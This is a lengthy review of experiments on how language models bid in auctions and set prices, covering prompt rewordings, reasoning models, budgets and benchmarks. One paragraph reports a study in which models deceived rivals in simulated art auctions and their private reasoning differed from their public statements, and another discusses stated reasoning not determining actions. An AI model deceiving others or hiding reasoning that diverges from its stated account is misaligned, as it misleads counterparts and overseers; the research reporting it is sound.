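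Gemma is also overrepresented in this group. It wrote 2,613 of the plans, three quarters of all its plans, and bid an average of 6.05 dollars below value after them. Most of these Gemma plans include words like "cautious" or "conservative" and a worry about overpaying. Without Gemma, the group's average error would be −3.20. Claude's 578 plans of this kind led to bids only 27 cents above value on average.

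Even so, which model wrote the plans doesn't fully explain the large errors. GPT-4o's bids after such plans are 4.41 dollars too low on average. Since its average distance from value across all plans is 3.01 dollars, its average distance after other plans is at most about 2.44. By the same arithmetic, Gemini's average distance is at least 5.61 dollars after these plans and at most 1.14 after the rest.

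The type of plan still leaves most of the variation in errors unexplained. The model and the prompt explain 18 percent of it, and adding all 18 keyword results raises this to 25 percent. For example, two plans that both propose bidding below value can lead to very different errors, one of 10 cents and the other of 10 dollars.

### Rewordings that change the bids, the words or neither

For each of 20 rewordings of the second-price prompt, Zhu and colleagues measured whether the models used more of the language the rewording was meant to encourage and whether they bid closer to value. The table sorts the rewordings by both results, counting only statistically significant changes. It uses the uncorrected test for the payoff-safety and payoff-tree texts.

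| | Bids closer to value | Bids no closer, or further away |
|---|---|---|
| **More of the intended language** | none | worst case; dominated bids; beliefs about rivals; rivals' beliefs about the bidder; risk-averse persona; risk-seeking persona; two clock descriptions; one framing in gains and losses |
| **No more of it** | payoff safety; payoff tree; common knowledge of rationality | listing rivals' possible bids; "price to win" rules; risk-neutral persona; backward induction; four other framings |

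No rewording significantly improved both.

The payoff-safety text tells the model to think of its bid as a maximum price and adds, "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." Plans to keep a profit margin don't account for this. With the text, the average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95, and all four models improved. But by the keyword rules, none of the 600 plans written with the text repeats the point. The share of plans that correctly state the payment rule stayed about the same, at 3.9 percent without the text and 2.8 percent with it.

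The count of zero understates how often these four models explain why bidding one's value is safe, because the search pattern was narrow. It matched only 3 of the 21,990 plans and could miss the same point made in other words. The judge used a broader definition and found such an explanation in 2.7 percent of the plans it read from these models.

The payoff tree has two paths. A bidder who bids higher than the others wins and pays the second-highest bid, and one who bids lower loses and pays nothing. The text then states that the bid determines the path, not the payment. Adding the payoff tree reduced the average distance further, to 1.29 dollars, but 33 percent of plans mentioned the second-price rule both with and without the tree.

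These are fairly small gains in money. If the models shaded by the same percentage at every value and their rivals bid truthfully, an average error of $3.20 would cost them about 5 percent of their profit. An error of $1.95 would cost 2 percent, and an error of $1.29 would cost 1 percent.

The most obvious explanation is that the models use the fact they have just read without restating it. Another is that mentioning a "maximum price" pushes bids up, which helps because these models usually bid too low. Claude's bids under the payoff-safety text average 30 cents above value, which fits the second explanation. Adding the same text to a first-price auction, where it would be false, could help separate the two. A model that understood the rules should notice the contradiction, while an upward push would make its overbidding worse.

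### Asking for reasoning

The payoff-safety text and the payoff tree give the model a useful fact. Several other prompts require the model to work out that fact itself, and these mostly change what it writes, not what it bids.

The worst-case prompt instructs the model to consider the worst result of each possible bid and look for a bid whose worst result is acceptable. With this prompt, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2 percent to 43 percent, but the bids' average distance from value fell only from $3.24 to $3.07. Plans that discussed worst cases led to bids no closer to value than plans that didn't.

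The question about worst cases may partly explain this result. A bidder who values the item at 30 makes nothing in the worst case, whether she bids 10, 20 or 30. If she bids 34, she could win and lose money by paying more than 30. Thinking about worst cases therefore rules out bids that are too high but gives no reason to prefer 30 to 20, and these models mostly bid too low. The results for individual models fit this explanation only partly. Claude, which often overbids, improved, but so did Gemma, while GPT-4o and Gemini got worse.

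The dominated-bids prompt is better because following it correctly leads to the right bid. It instructs the model to identify and eliminate all dominated bids, which are those for which some other bid is never worse and sometimes better. In this auction, that rules out every bid except the bidder's value. The share of plans that use the language of dominance rose from zero to 20.5 percent, but bids improved only slightly, from 3.24 to 2.88, a change well within the range of chance.

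A third prompt asks the model to list its rivals' possible bids, find the best response to each and consider whether one strategy works regardless. These are the steps of the standard proof that bidding one's value is optimal. The average distance was 3.28 dollars, about the same as before. Asking for reasoning can work when the prompt specifies which comparison to make. In the 2025 experiments by Shah and colleagues, instructions to check a bid against higher and lower ones removed most of the error.

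Asking the models how rivals will behave, which made all four bid worse, raised the share of plans with speculation about opponents from 28 to 43 percent. A more elaborate prompt, about what rivals think the model will do, raised the share to 51 percent. The average distance also rose, from 3.16 to 3.87 dollars, though that increase could be chance. Some of the extra talk about opponents is probably just the models repeating words from the prompt.

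In some games, unlike the second-price auction, the best move depends on what a player believes. Even in those games, more accurate beliefs may not lead to better moves. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested models in games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker, and compared their moves with the beliefs they stated. The moves were no more likely to follow the stated beliefs when those beliefs were more accurate.

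### Allowing for twenty tests

Even if none of the 20 rewordings had any effect, about one would appear to change bids at the usual 5 percent significance level. To deal with this, Zhu and colleagues treated four comparisons (payoff safety, the payoff tree, the worst-case prompt and the "price to win" rules) as primary and judged them without a correction for multiple testing. By that standard, the improvements from the payoff-safety text (p = 0.015) and the payoff tree (p = 0.017) are significant.

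They also report results with all 20 tests counted equally. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The payoff tree's p-value is the fifth smallest, so its corrected value is 0.017 × 20 ÷ 5 = 0.068. The payoff-safety text has the same corrected value. Both are just above the 5 percent level, and neither passes the stricter check that treats the four models as the only independent units.

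The improvements are probably real, since both texts helped all four models and both make the same point about payment. The evidence that the models' language didn't change is stronger for the payment rule than for understanding in general. Zhu and colleagues showed that the rate of correct statements of the payment rule changed by less than 5 percentage points, but their counting rules miss any ideas they don't cover.

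### What a plan can't reveal

Models bid better when their plans correctly state the payment rule. Under the payoff-safety text, bids that follow such plans are 1.40 dollars closer to value than the rest. But the text's total improvement of 1.25 dollars did not come from getting models to state the rule more often, because the text lowered the share of such plans by 1.1 percentage points. That drop alone would move the average bid less than 2 cents further from value (1.1 percent of 1.40 dollars).

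Zhu and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation, using several signs of understanding. Their best estimate is that almost none of the improvement came with a change in what the models wrote, though the share could be as high as 35 percent with the payoff-safety text and 15 percent with the payoff tree. These limits apply only to the kinds of statement they counted and depend on the method's assumptions.

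Since the bids changed, something in the computation behind them must have changed too, but the plans don't show what. A model may have taken the payment rule into account without mentioning it, or changed its bid for a reason unrelated to the rule.

A model's written reasons may not determine its decision, even when they come first. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested this by having gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, find its way through a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. In 753 decisions, they could identify where the text committed to a move. The model's forced choice had settled before that point in all but one of them, typically 523 tokens earlier.

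Still, when Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning copied from a different decision, its forced moves followed the copied text. A bidder's choice could similarly begin to form before its plan mentions an amount and still depend on the plan's text. The close match between planned and actual bids is compatible with this, because it shows only that the model had settled on the amount by the time it wrote it down.

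A model's plan is therefore useful evidence of what it will bid if the plan includes an amount, or at least whether to bid higher or lower. Phrases such as "maximize profit", "worst case" or "dominant strategy" are much weaker evidence that the bid will be good. Newer models are far more likely than these four to explain correctly why they should bid their value, but their explanations still have to be checked against their bids.

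### Tactics without a benchmark

Such a check requires a known optimal bid. *Do Language Models Deceive?*, a 2026 study of simulated art auctions, reports that models behaved deceptively in 44 percent of competitive interactions without being told to. The models labeled their own tactics with terms such as false disinterest and strategic misdirection, and their private reasoning differed from their public statements.

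These labels show that models can describe themselves as cunning, but not that their tactics were profitable. The models had to estimate each artwork's value themselves, and their estimates rose by orders of magnitude when they were given information about its provenance. Without an assigned value, there is no benchmark bid and no way to calculate profit. A model that pretends to be uninterested in a painting and then buys it for 500 dollars may have found a bargain or overpaid badly, and it could describe its tactic the same way in both cases.

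## Reasoning models: the same instruction, much better bids

Given the same profit instruction as GPT-4o, the reasoning model GPT-5 mini bids almost exactly the benchmark in sealed auctions with private values. This suggests that the older models fail to work out the right bid, rather than that they pursue profit only weakly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these auctions are textbook examples and a newer model may recall the solutions. In a market where no textbook gives the right price, even the best recent models miss a good deal of the available profit.

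### GPT-5 mini in sealed and clock auctions

Shah and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same prompts as their other four models. The table compares its SMAD with GPT-4o's. Each GPT-5 mini figure comes from 87 bids.

| Auction | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 0.08% | 27.6% |
| Second-price, independent values | 0.20% | 8.7% |
| Second-price, partly shared values | 1.36% | 10.7% |

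In first-price auctions, GPT-5 mini's average error is about 1 cent, no more than rounding to the permitted 10-cent steps would produce, and all 87 bids are within 2 percent of the benchmark. In second-price auctions with independent values, 86 of 87 bids are within 2 percent. The errors add up to about 4 dollars, so a single underbid of that size could account for all of them. When values have a shared part, 17 percent of the bids are more than 2 percent off, and all of those are too low, by about 2 dollars on average.

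The first-price result is the most informative about the pursuit of profit, because the goals compared earlier lead to different bids in that auction. GPT-5 mini's bids fit only the goal of maximizing expected profit. The copies it bids against also bid two thirds of their values, so its bids are the best reply to the rivals it faces.

Shah and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini produced no usable bids in the clock auctions. It stated the dominant strategy but did not complete the step-by-step procedure in any run, so a bidding program that behaved this way would earn nothing. GPT-4o, which bids much worse than GPT-5 mini in sealed auctions, completed the procedure and dropped out very close to its value.

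At least one newer model avoids this problem. In the clock auctions run by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out at prices an average of 49 cents from its value, about one step of the clock. Its average error rose to $2.12 when the prompt said that bidders' values had a shared part, although the right strategy is the same.

### Four newer models in second-price auctions

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in sealed second-price auctions. With the ordinary wording, these models' bids differed from their values by an average of 3 cents, compared with about $3.20 for the four older models. The payoff-safety text and the payoff tree improved the older models' bids, but the newer models' bids had almost no error left to correct.

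The table shows how often each model's plan was mainly a formal argument that bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, and how often the plan stated that conclusion informally. It covers all versions of the prompt, not just the ordinary wording.

| Model | Formal argument | Informal statement | Average error after a formal argument | Average error after other plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 27% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
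| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 52% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 28% | $1.55 | $0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 26% | $0.20 | $0.61 |

Formal arguments made up at most 1.2 percent of any older model's plans. The language model judge found that 45 percent of the newer models' plans explained why bidding one's value is safe, compared with 2.7 percent of the older models' plans.

The reasoning models bid well more often than they explain their bids well. Only 38 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans contain the right strategy or an argument for it, yet its average error with the ordinary wording is 12 cents. The keyword rules also misclassified some of the better explanations. They counted 198 of GPT-5's plans as contradicting its bids because remarks such as "shading only increases the chance of losing" contain the word "shading". All 198 bids were within 50 cents of value.

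A formal argument can also lead to a bad bid. When Zhu and colleagues reworded the rules of a second-price auction so that the other bids set a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to 8.70 dollars. Claude derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, (n − 1)/n of value, in 145 plans, most of them under this wording. With three bidders, that bid is too low by a third of value in a second-price auction, or about 8.17 dollars on average. This is close to Claude's actual error, so it seems to have used the formula nearly every time. Against rivals who bid their values, this would reduce its profit by 26 percent.

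GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 both bid as if they were in a first-price auction, but GPT-4o shaded its bids by a rough margin, while Claude Sonnet 5 used the exact first-price formula. The same rewording raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid their values.

### Choosing from a menu of bids

GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o differ in much more than reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The bid-menu experiments by Khaleti and colleagues come closer, because they test each small model with both more and fewer tokens for reasoning.

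In an invented example of the task, the prompt gives a private value of 100 dollars and five possible bids. The model has to work out the last column.

| Option | Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $85 | 70% | $10.50 |
| B | $70 | 45% | $13.50 |
| C | $90 | 78% | $7.80 |
| D | $75 | 55% | $13.75 |
| E | $80 | 64% | $12.80 |

Option D is best. Option C has the best chance of winning but earns little more than half as much.

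Khaleti and colleagues compared a model's choices with a calculator's and measured how much of the gap closed when the model could reason. For example, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, earned 71.8 percent of the best available profit without reasoning and 82.9 percent with 768 tokens of reasoning. The calculator earned 98.1 percent, so reasoning closed 11.1 points of the 26.3-point gap, or 42 percent.

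In the first three columns of figures below, the researchers made the model reason for exactly the number of tokens shown. In the last two, it could stop earlier.

| Model | 256 | 512 | 768 | Up to 1,024 | Up to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9% | 30% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 15% | 17% | 42% | 49% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% | 50% | 72% | 91% | 100% |
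| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 28% | 66% | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8% | 36% | 72% | 89% | 100% |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 3% | 56% | 65% | 72% | not run |

The models improve very little in the first 256 tokens. Most of the improvement comes later, when they reach the end of the menu. When DeepSeek or one of the Qwen models finished its list between 512 and 768 tokens, it chose correctly in 84 to 89 percent of cases. Asking for a complete list didn't help when the token limit was low. Telling Qwen3-8B to end by listing every option's expected profit lowered its result at 768 tokens by 22 points, largely because the longer lists no longer fit.

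In the example menu, a model could miss option D by running out of tokens before reaching it or by miscalculating a profit. It could also find that D is the best so far, run out of tokens before finishing E, and answer C. Or it could finish all five calculations, with D highest, and still answer C. With a limit of 768 tokens, running out before reaching the best option or before finishing the list accounts for 73 to 79 percent of the Qwen models' shortfall. For Granite, 61 percent of the shortfall comes from finishing the list but not choosing its best option, and 22 percent comes from arithmetic errors.

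Tight limits on reasoning save very little money. DeepSeek and the Qwen models needed about half a cent to a cent's worth of tokens per decision to finish reasoning on their own, while the best available profit in every eBay menu was at least $1.75.

### An answer lost in the readout

Phi-4-mini-reasoning's 42 percent depends partly on how Khaleti and colleagues extracted its answers. A model may not have answered after 768 tokens, so they added a request for one option letter and took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability.

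A reasoning model normally writes a marker between its reasoning and its answer. In the first version, the researchers added their request without this marker, as if the model were still reasoning. Phi's reasoning named a choice in 60 percent of cases, and that choice was the best option 94 percent of the time. The extracted letter was the best option in only 55 percent of those cases.

When the researchers added the marker before asking for the answer, the letter matched Phi's stated choice in 95 percent of cases. The share of the gap that Phi closed doubled from 42 to 84 percent. On a second set of menus, from a simulated advertising market called AuctionNet, the share rose from 24 to 81 percent. Adding the marker made much less difference to the other models, and none to Qwen3-4B.

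The measurement accounts for much of why Phi, in the first version, appeared to identify the most profitable bid and then choose another. Granite's errors are different, because its extracted letters usually match its stated choices, and both are often wrong.

### Pricing without a textbook formula

In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), Ahmed, Cai and colleagues tested eleven recent models as merchants in a market with much less information. In each round, the merchant offers a product and a price to each of 24 customers. The product has three attributes with five levels each, making 125 possible versions, and the merchant doesn't know what each customer prefers. Three rule-based rivals compete for every sale and adjust their prices after each win or loss.

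Each customer buys the offer with the largest difference between its value to them and its price. Suppose a customer values one version at $95, the best rival offer would leave them $10 better off, and the version costs the merchant $78 to make. Any price below $85 wins the sale. A price of $84 earns the merchant $6, while a price of $80 earns only $2. This is a first-price auction in reverse, where a merchant who charges too little makes the same kind of mistake as a bidder who bids too high.

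Every model received the same instruction to maximize total points, defined as price minus cost, over all rounds and customers. Over about 79 rounds, average profit ranged from $266 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning to $2,976 for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The table shows three models at different settings.

| Model and setting | Total profit | Auctions won | Profit per win |
|---|---|---|---|
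| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | $266 | 36% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | $821 | 62% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, high | $1,936 | 76% | $1.38 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | $941 | 62% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5, high | $1,705 | 77% | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | $2,693 | 77% | $1.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | $2,769 | 68% | $2.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking, extra high | $2,976 | 68% | $2.39 |

More reasoning greatly increases the two GPT models' profits. The effect on Claude Opus 4.6's profits is small and not statistically significant. The GPT-5.5 figures at the highest reasoning setting come from three runs instead of ten.

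Across models, Ahmed and colleagues found that total profit correlated at 0.99 with profit per win and at 0.88 with the share of auctions won. Part of this difference arises because total profit is the number of wins times the profit per win, and profit per win varies about sixfold between models while win rates vary only about twofold. GPT-5.5 gives clearer evidence that price matters. At the extra-high setting, it won the same share of auctions as at the high setting but earned 58 percent more.

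Ahmed and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as going from losing sales to charging too little. With high reasoning, the profit it missed by losing winnable sales fell from $7,703 to $1,570, while the profit it gave up by underpricing rose from $3,054 to $5,058. But it also won more than twice as often, and the amount it gave up per win fell from about $4.45 to $3.50, so its pricing improved too.

Even Claude Opus 4.6 earned only 32 percent of the maximum possible with hindsight. That maximum assumes knowledge of every customer's preferences and every rival's offer, so no real merchant could reach it. Thompson sampling, a simple algorithm that learns only from whether each offer won or lost, is a fairer comparison. It earned $1,426. GPT-5.4 earned less than a fifth of that amount without reasoning, but about a third more than that amount with high reasoning.

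Reasoning doesn't prevent costly mistakes in this market. Half of the customers changed their preferences partway through, without notice. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking had won 30 of 34 rounds with one customer by offering the same product at 85 dollars. After that customer's preferences changed, it kept losing and concluded that its rivals must have lower costs. It went back to the old product at the lowest price it could afford and won none of the remaining 35 rounds. It was still trying to make a profitable sale but had misdiagnosed why it was losing.

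### Weak pursuit of profit or a failed calculation

The older models' errors could mean that the instruction to maximize profit has too little influence on their bids, or that they pursue profit but fail to work out which bid earns the most.

GPT-5 mini's first-price bids show that the prompt is clear enough for a model to find the most profitable bid, but not that GPT-4o was trying to find it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 mini later and differently, which may have made it better at following instructions as well as at calculating. We can't separate these two improvements by comparing the models' bids.

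The experiments that vary reasoning within one model are better evidence. In the bid menu experiments, extra tokens alone, with the same model and goal, bring the bids of five of the six models close to the calculator's. If the poor bids came from a lack of interest in profit, more time to calculate should not improve them. GPT-5.4's sevenfold increase in profit as a merchant, with the same objective, is similar evidence.

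GPT-4o's bids also fit a failed calculation better than a competing goal. It shades its bids in both first-price and second-price auctions. The rule of thumb described earlier could explain this, but neither caution nor a goal of winning as often as possible without losing money does.

Some evidence does suggest that some models pursue profit only weakly. For DeepSeek and the Qwen models, the highest bid still accounts for 38 to 45 percent of wrong answers after the readout is corrected, compared with about 18 percent if they chose wrong options at random. This could reflect a preference for winning, though it has little effect once the models have enough tokens. Granite stops on its own after about 560 tokens and still often fails to choose the option that ranks first by its own figures. But its wrong answers are hardly more likely than chance to be the highest bid, so they don't suggest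 that winning is its main goal.

The comparison therefore suggests that the weaker models bid badly mainly because they failed to calculate the best bid. But the better models may have recalled the answer instead of calculating it. A first-price auction with three bidders and equally likely values is a standard textbook exercise, and a model can bid correctly by remembering that the answer is two thirds of its value. Shah and colleagues also presented an early version of their study at a workshop in 2023, well before OpenAI released GPT-5 mini. It is unknown whether the model's training data included anything from that study.

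Claude Sonnet 5 used the first-price formula in a second-price auction, which looks like recall triggered by unfamiliar wording. GPT-5 mini made much larger errors in common-value auctions, as one would expect if it did best on the most familiar problems, but those auctions are also harder to solve. The bid menus suggest that recall isn't the whole explanation, because their chances of winning come from eBay prices and no memorized fraction gives the right choice. But the models that solved the menus are not the ones that bid two thirds of their values.

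A small change to the first-price auction would test whether a model is recalling the answer. Each bidder's value would be the higher of two random draws between 0 and 49, so a bidder with two rivals would have to beat four draws. When all four are below her value, the highest averages four fifths of it, which raises the benchmark bid from two thirds of value to four fifths. With a value of 30, a model that worked this out would bid 24, and one that recalled the usual fraction would bid 20.

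It is also unclear how much GPT-5 mini's bidding depends on the profit instruction. The prompts Zhu and colleagues print don't include one, and GPT-5 mini still bids its value in their second-price auctions. But several goals lead to that bid, so this doesn't show how it would bid in a first-price auction without the instruction. Its first-price bids vary so little that even a modest effect of the instruction would be easy to see. If it still bid two thirds of its value when told to win as often as possible without losing money, its accuracy would come more from a default way of bidding than from the goal in the prompt.

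## Several items and a fixed budget

When a bidder buys several items from a fixed budget, a profitable purchase can still be a mistake, because the same money might have earned more on a later item. Models from 2023 pursued different items depending on whether their goal was profit or the number of items won, but a simple bidding rule sometimes beat them. More recent models earn vastly different amounts from the same budget. The optimal bid isn't known in any of these experiments, so the results can show which bidder did better but not how close any came to the best possible result.

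### What a budget changes

In an invented example, a bidder has 100 dollars to spend on three items, sold one after another in ascending clock auctions.

| Item | Value to her | Price at which the last rival leaves | Profit if she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Second | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Third | 75 | 50 | 25 |

If she follows the rule for a single item and stays in while the price is below her value, she wins the first two items, has nothing left for the third, and makes a total profit of 40 dollars. If she lets the first item go, she wins the other two and makes 55 dollars, because she gives up a profit of 10 dollars on the first item and gains 25 dollars on the third.

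The 25 dollars are the opportunity cost of the first item, the profit she gives up by spending the money there. She should leave the first auction when the price reaches 35 dollars, because above that she would make less than 25 dollars on the item. With 200 dollars she could afford all three items, so the opportunity cost would be zero and she should stay until 60 dollars, as in an auction without a budget.

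For a bidder with many small purchases to make, there is a general formula. If an extra dollar spent elsewhere earns a profit of λ dollars, then

highest price worth paying = value ÷ (1 + λ)

The third item earns 50 cents per dollar, so for an item worth $60 the formula gives $40. At that price she makes $20, the same as $40 would earn elsewhere. The answer in the example is $35 instead of $40 only because the money left after two purchases is too little to buy anything.

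λ is hard to work out because it depends on future prices, which depend on what rivals want and how much money they have left. A bidder can even gain by bidding on something she doesn't want. Suppose her only rival has $60, and she pushes the price of the current item from $20 to $40 before dropping out. The rival pays $40 and has $20 left, so she can win the next item for slightly more than $20. But if the rival drops out first, she has to buy the item she doesn't want.

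These games therefore have no simple benchmark bid like two thirds of value. Khaleti and colleagues point out that richer bidding tasks, unlike their own bid menus, have no exact right answer. Researchers instead compare a model's profit with that of other models, people or a simple rule, and a model can come first because its rivals bid badly.

### How AucArena works

*Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduces AucArena, a simulation of this kind. The first experiments used models that are now very old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude Instant 1.2, and Google's PaLM 2.

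An auctioneer offers the items one at a time, and the bidders know from the start which items will be sold. In each round, a bidder either raises the highest bid by at least a set minimum or withdraws from that item. The last remaining bidder wins the item and pays its own final bid. All bids are public.

Each item has a true value, described as its resale value, which the bidders don't know. They receive an estimate, which Chen and colleagues set 10 percent too high. An item worth $2,000 is estimated at $2,200, so a model that pays the full estimate loses $200.

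The models go through a cycle of four steps:

1. Before the first item, the model writes a plan and gives each item a priority from 1 to 3.
2. It bids on the current item or withdraws.
3. After the sale, it updates its "beliefs", a record of its remaining budget and of what each bidder has won and earned.
4. It revises its priorities for the remaining items.

Chen and colleagues corrected mistakes in this record before the next item came up, so models that kept poor records look better in the results than they would have without the corrections.

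The goal also differs from the profit instruction in the single-item experiments. In the printed prompt, the goal is to have the highest profit at the end of the auction "compared to all other bidders". Suppose a bidder can make $1,000 while a rival makes $2,000, or $500 while the rival makes nothing. The first outcome earns her more, but only the second puts her ahead of the rival, as the prompt requires. A model that drives up prices to reduce its rivals' profits may therefore be following the prompt correctly.

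### Broken rules and stated priorities

Chen and colleagues studied rule-breaking by having pairs of identically configured bidders compete for ten items, each bidder with a budget of $10,000 or $20,000. They counted a bid as failed if, for example, it was below the current highest bid or above the bidder's remaining budget. The failure rate is the percentage of bids that failed.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 had the lowest failure rates and made the fewest mistakes about their own and their rivals' finances. The other three models frequently got basic facts wrong. Chen and colleagues show the failure rates only in a chart whose scale ends at 20 percent. The rates combine bids that were too low with bids that were over budget, so they don't show how often a model bid more than it had.

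The table shows how closely the models followed their own priorities. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The current plan is the one in force just before bidding on each item starts.

| Model | Initial priority and number of bids | Current priority and number of bids | Current priority and winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
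| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The models bid more often on items they had just ranked highly, except for PaLM 2, whose bids were more or less unrelated to its plan. The initial plans predicted the models' bids much less well than these recent rankings did. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a sensible bidder changes its plan when a rival runs out of money or an item sells for more than expected.

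Even the best of these correlations are far below the 0.97 to 0.99 between planned and actual bids in the second-price auctions, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. A plan for a sealed bid usually includes the bid itself, while a priority from 1 to 3 doesn't determine how many bids the item will need. Winning also depends on the rival. When two copies of GPT-4 both give an item top priority, only one can win it, so the values in the last column stay low even if both follow their plans faithfully.

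Chen and colleagues also moved the two expensive items to the beginning, middle or end of the auction to see whether models would save money for them. When these items came last, GPT-4 initially gave the eight cheap items an average priority of 1.3 and the expensive ones 3.0 and 2.9. PaLM 2 gave nearly every item between 2.0 and 2.3. Most of the models saved money for the expensive items and then bid freely on the remaining items.

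Saving for expensive items isn't always the best use of the money. In the item list printed in a later version of the paper, every item is worth twice its starting price, so at that price each dollar spent earns a dollar of profit on both a $1,000 item and a $5,000 item. With a tight budget, the better purchase is the item whose price rivals bid up less relative to its value. The models' priorities are good evidence that most of them could plan ahead, but weaker evidence that they planned for the right items.

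Planning seemed to raise profits. When three copies of the same model competed, the copy that revised its plan after each item generally earned the most, followed by the copy with a fixed plan and then the one without a plan.

### Profit bidders and item bidders

Unlike the single-item studies, AucArena compares bidders told to pursue different goals. Chen and colleagues put two "profit bidders", told to earn as much as possible, in the same auction as two "item bidders", told to win as many items as possible. Each pair consisted of one GPT-4 and one GPT-3.5. The auction had 16 cheap items and four expensive ones.

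With a budget of $30,000 each, profit bidders' wins were concentrated more on the expensive items and item bidders' wins on the cheap ones, as their goals would suggest. With $10,000 each, the difference was much smaller. Profit bidders competed harder for cheap items, which left item bidders some chances to win expensive ones.

A bidder with little money may not be able to win an expensive item, and cheap items can earn as much per dollar, so a good profit bidder might compete for them too. The overlap at $10,000 therefore doesn't mean that the goal had stopped affecting the bids.

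This is the best evidence so far that changing the goal in a prompt changes what a model buys. But it concerns which items the model chooses, while the difficulty in first-price auctions was choosing how much to bid. A model can go after the expensive items to increase profit and still pay too much for them. The comparison also uses winning bids instead of profits, so it doesn't show how well either group pursued its goal.

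### A simple rule and a few people

As a baseline, Chen and colleagues added a bidder that follows a fixed rule. It bids at most four or five times on any item, each time raising the highest bid by the minimum of 10 percent. It doesn't plan or consider what the item is worth.

They ranked this bidder and the five models with TrueSkill, which estimates players' skill from the results of multiplayer games. GPT-4 stood out among the models, but with a budget of $20,000 the five-bid rule clearly outperformed all of them. It did less well with $10,000, when knowing which items to skip matters more.

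The rule does well with the larger budget partly because its rivals spend heavily on early items, which lets it buy later ones cheaply. It also stops after a few small raises, which protects it from bidding wars. Chen and colleagues describe similar luck for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the later version, where the model made good profits on some expensive items mainly because few rivals still had money.

The later version also compares models with four graduate students. In each auction, one student, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo each had $20,000 to bid on ten items. The table gives average profits, with the average number of items won in brackets.

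| Order of items | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $8,713 (5.0) | $3,325 (1.0) | $7,238 (3.8) |
| Cheapest first | $7,525 (5.0) | $2,875 (1.3) | $10,863 (3.8) |
| Most expensive first | $8,288 (4.3) | $950 (0.5) | $10,025 (5.0) |

The clearest budget mistake occurred in the auctions that sold the cheapest items first. GPT-4 Turbo won more items than the people did but earned about 30 percent less, because it made about $1,500 per item and they made about $2,900. According to Chen and colleagues, the people saved their money for the valuable items at the end. In the market run by Ahmed and colleagues, total profit also followed profit per win more closely than the number of wins.

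Four people are too few to show that humans in general do better, and in the random order GPT-4 Turbo earned more than they did. If nobody else had bid, $20,000 would have bought items worth $40,000, so the profit could not have exceeded $20,000. No bidder facing two rivals could expect that much, but it is unclear how much less the best strategy would earn.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's problem was underspending. In one auction, it had $15,000 left and estimated that an item starting at $5,000 was worth $11,000. It withdrew because it thought it didn't have enough money to compete, and described this as "in line with my primary objective" of earning the highest profit. If it had bid $5,000 and a rival had raised the price, it would have owed nothing. Winning at $5,000 would have earned it $5,000. Unspent money earns nothing in this game, so this kind of caution fails to maximize profit, just as reckless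 bidding does.

Practice helped people more than it helped GPT-4. In another test, five students each played ten auctions against five models and the rule bidder. They generally improved after two or three auctions. GPT-4 received a summary of lessons from its earlier auctions, but its ranking didn't improve consistently.

In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt AucArena as one of ten tasks in a general framework for simulating groups of agents. Over 30 samples, their results matched the original's within a margin they had set in advance, so the findings don't seem to depend on one team's code. They then ran GPT-4o in the auction with sets of components designed for other tasks. Without any memory of earlier sales, it scored 38 percent lower than with AucArena's own set-up. With a memory designed for a social conversation task, it scored only 8 percent lower. Part of the model's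 apparent skill with a budget therefore comes from having a record of what has happened.

### Buying stock with limited funds

Chen and colleagues corrected failed bids in AucArena. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested models under a harsher rule, in which a bid that exceeds the bidder's funds wins nothing. It is unrelated to the similarly named *MarketBench*, in which models bid for tasks.

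Twenty models each run a shop for six periods. In each period they buy stock from a supplier in a sealed first-price auction, then set retail prices and write an advertising slogan, which affects how many customers see their offers. Each model starts with $22,500. The supplier's goods cost $300,000 in total at the minimum prices, or $15,000 per shop, so a model can afford more than an equal share at those prices.

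Zheng and colleagues preferred first-price auctions because they thought bidding one's value would be optimal in a second-price auction. That is true for a single item, but not once a budget binds, as the three-item example shows.

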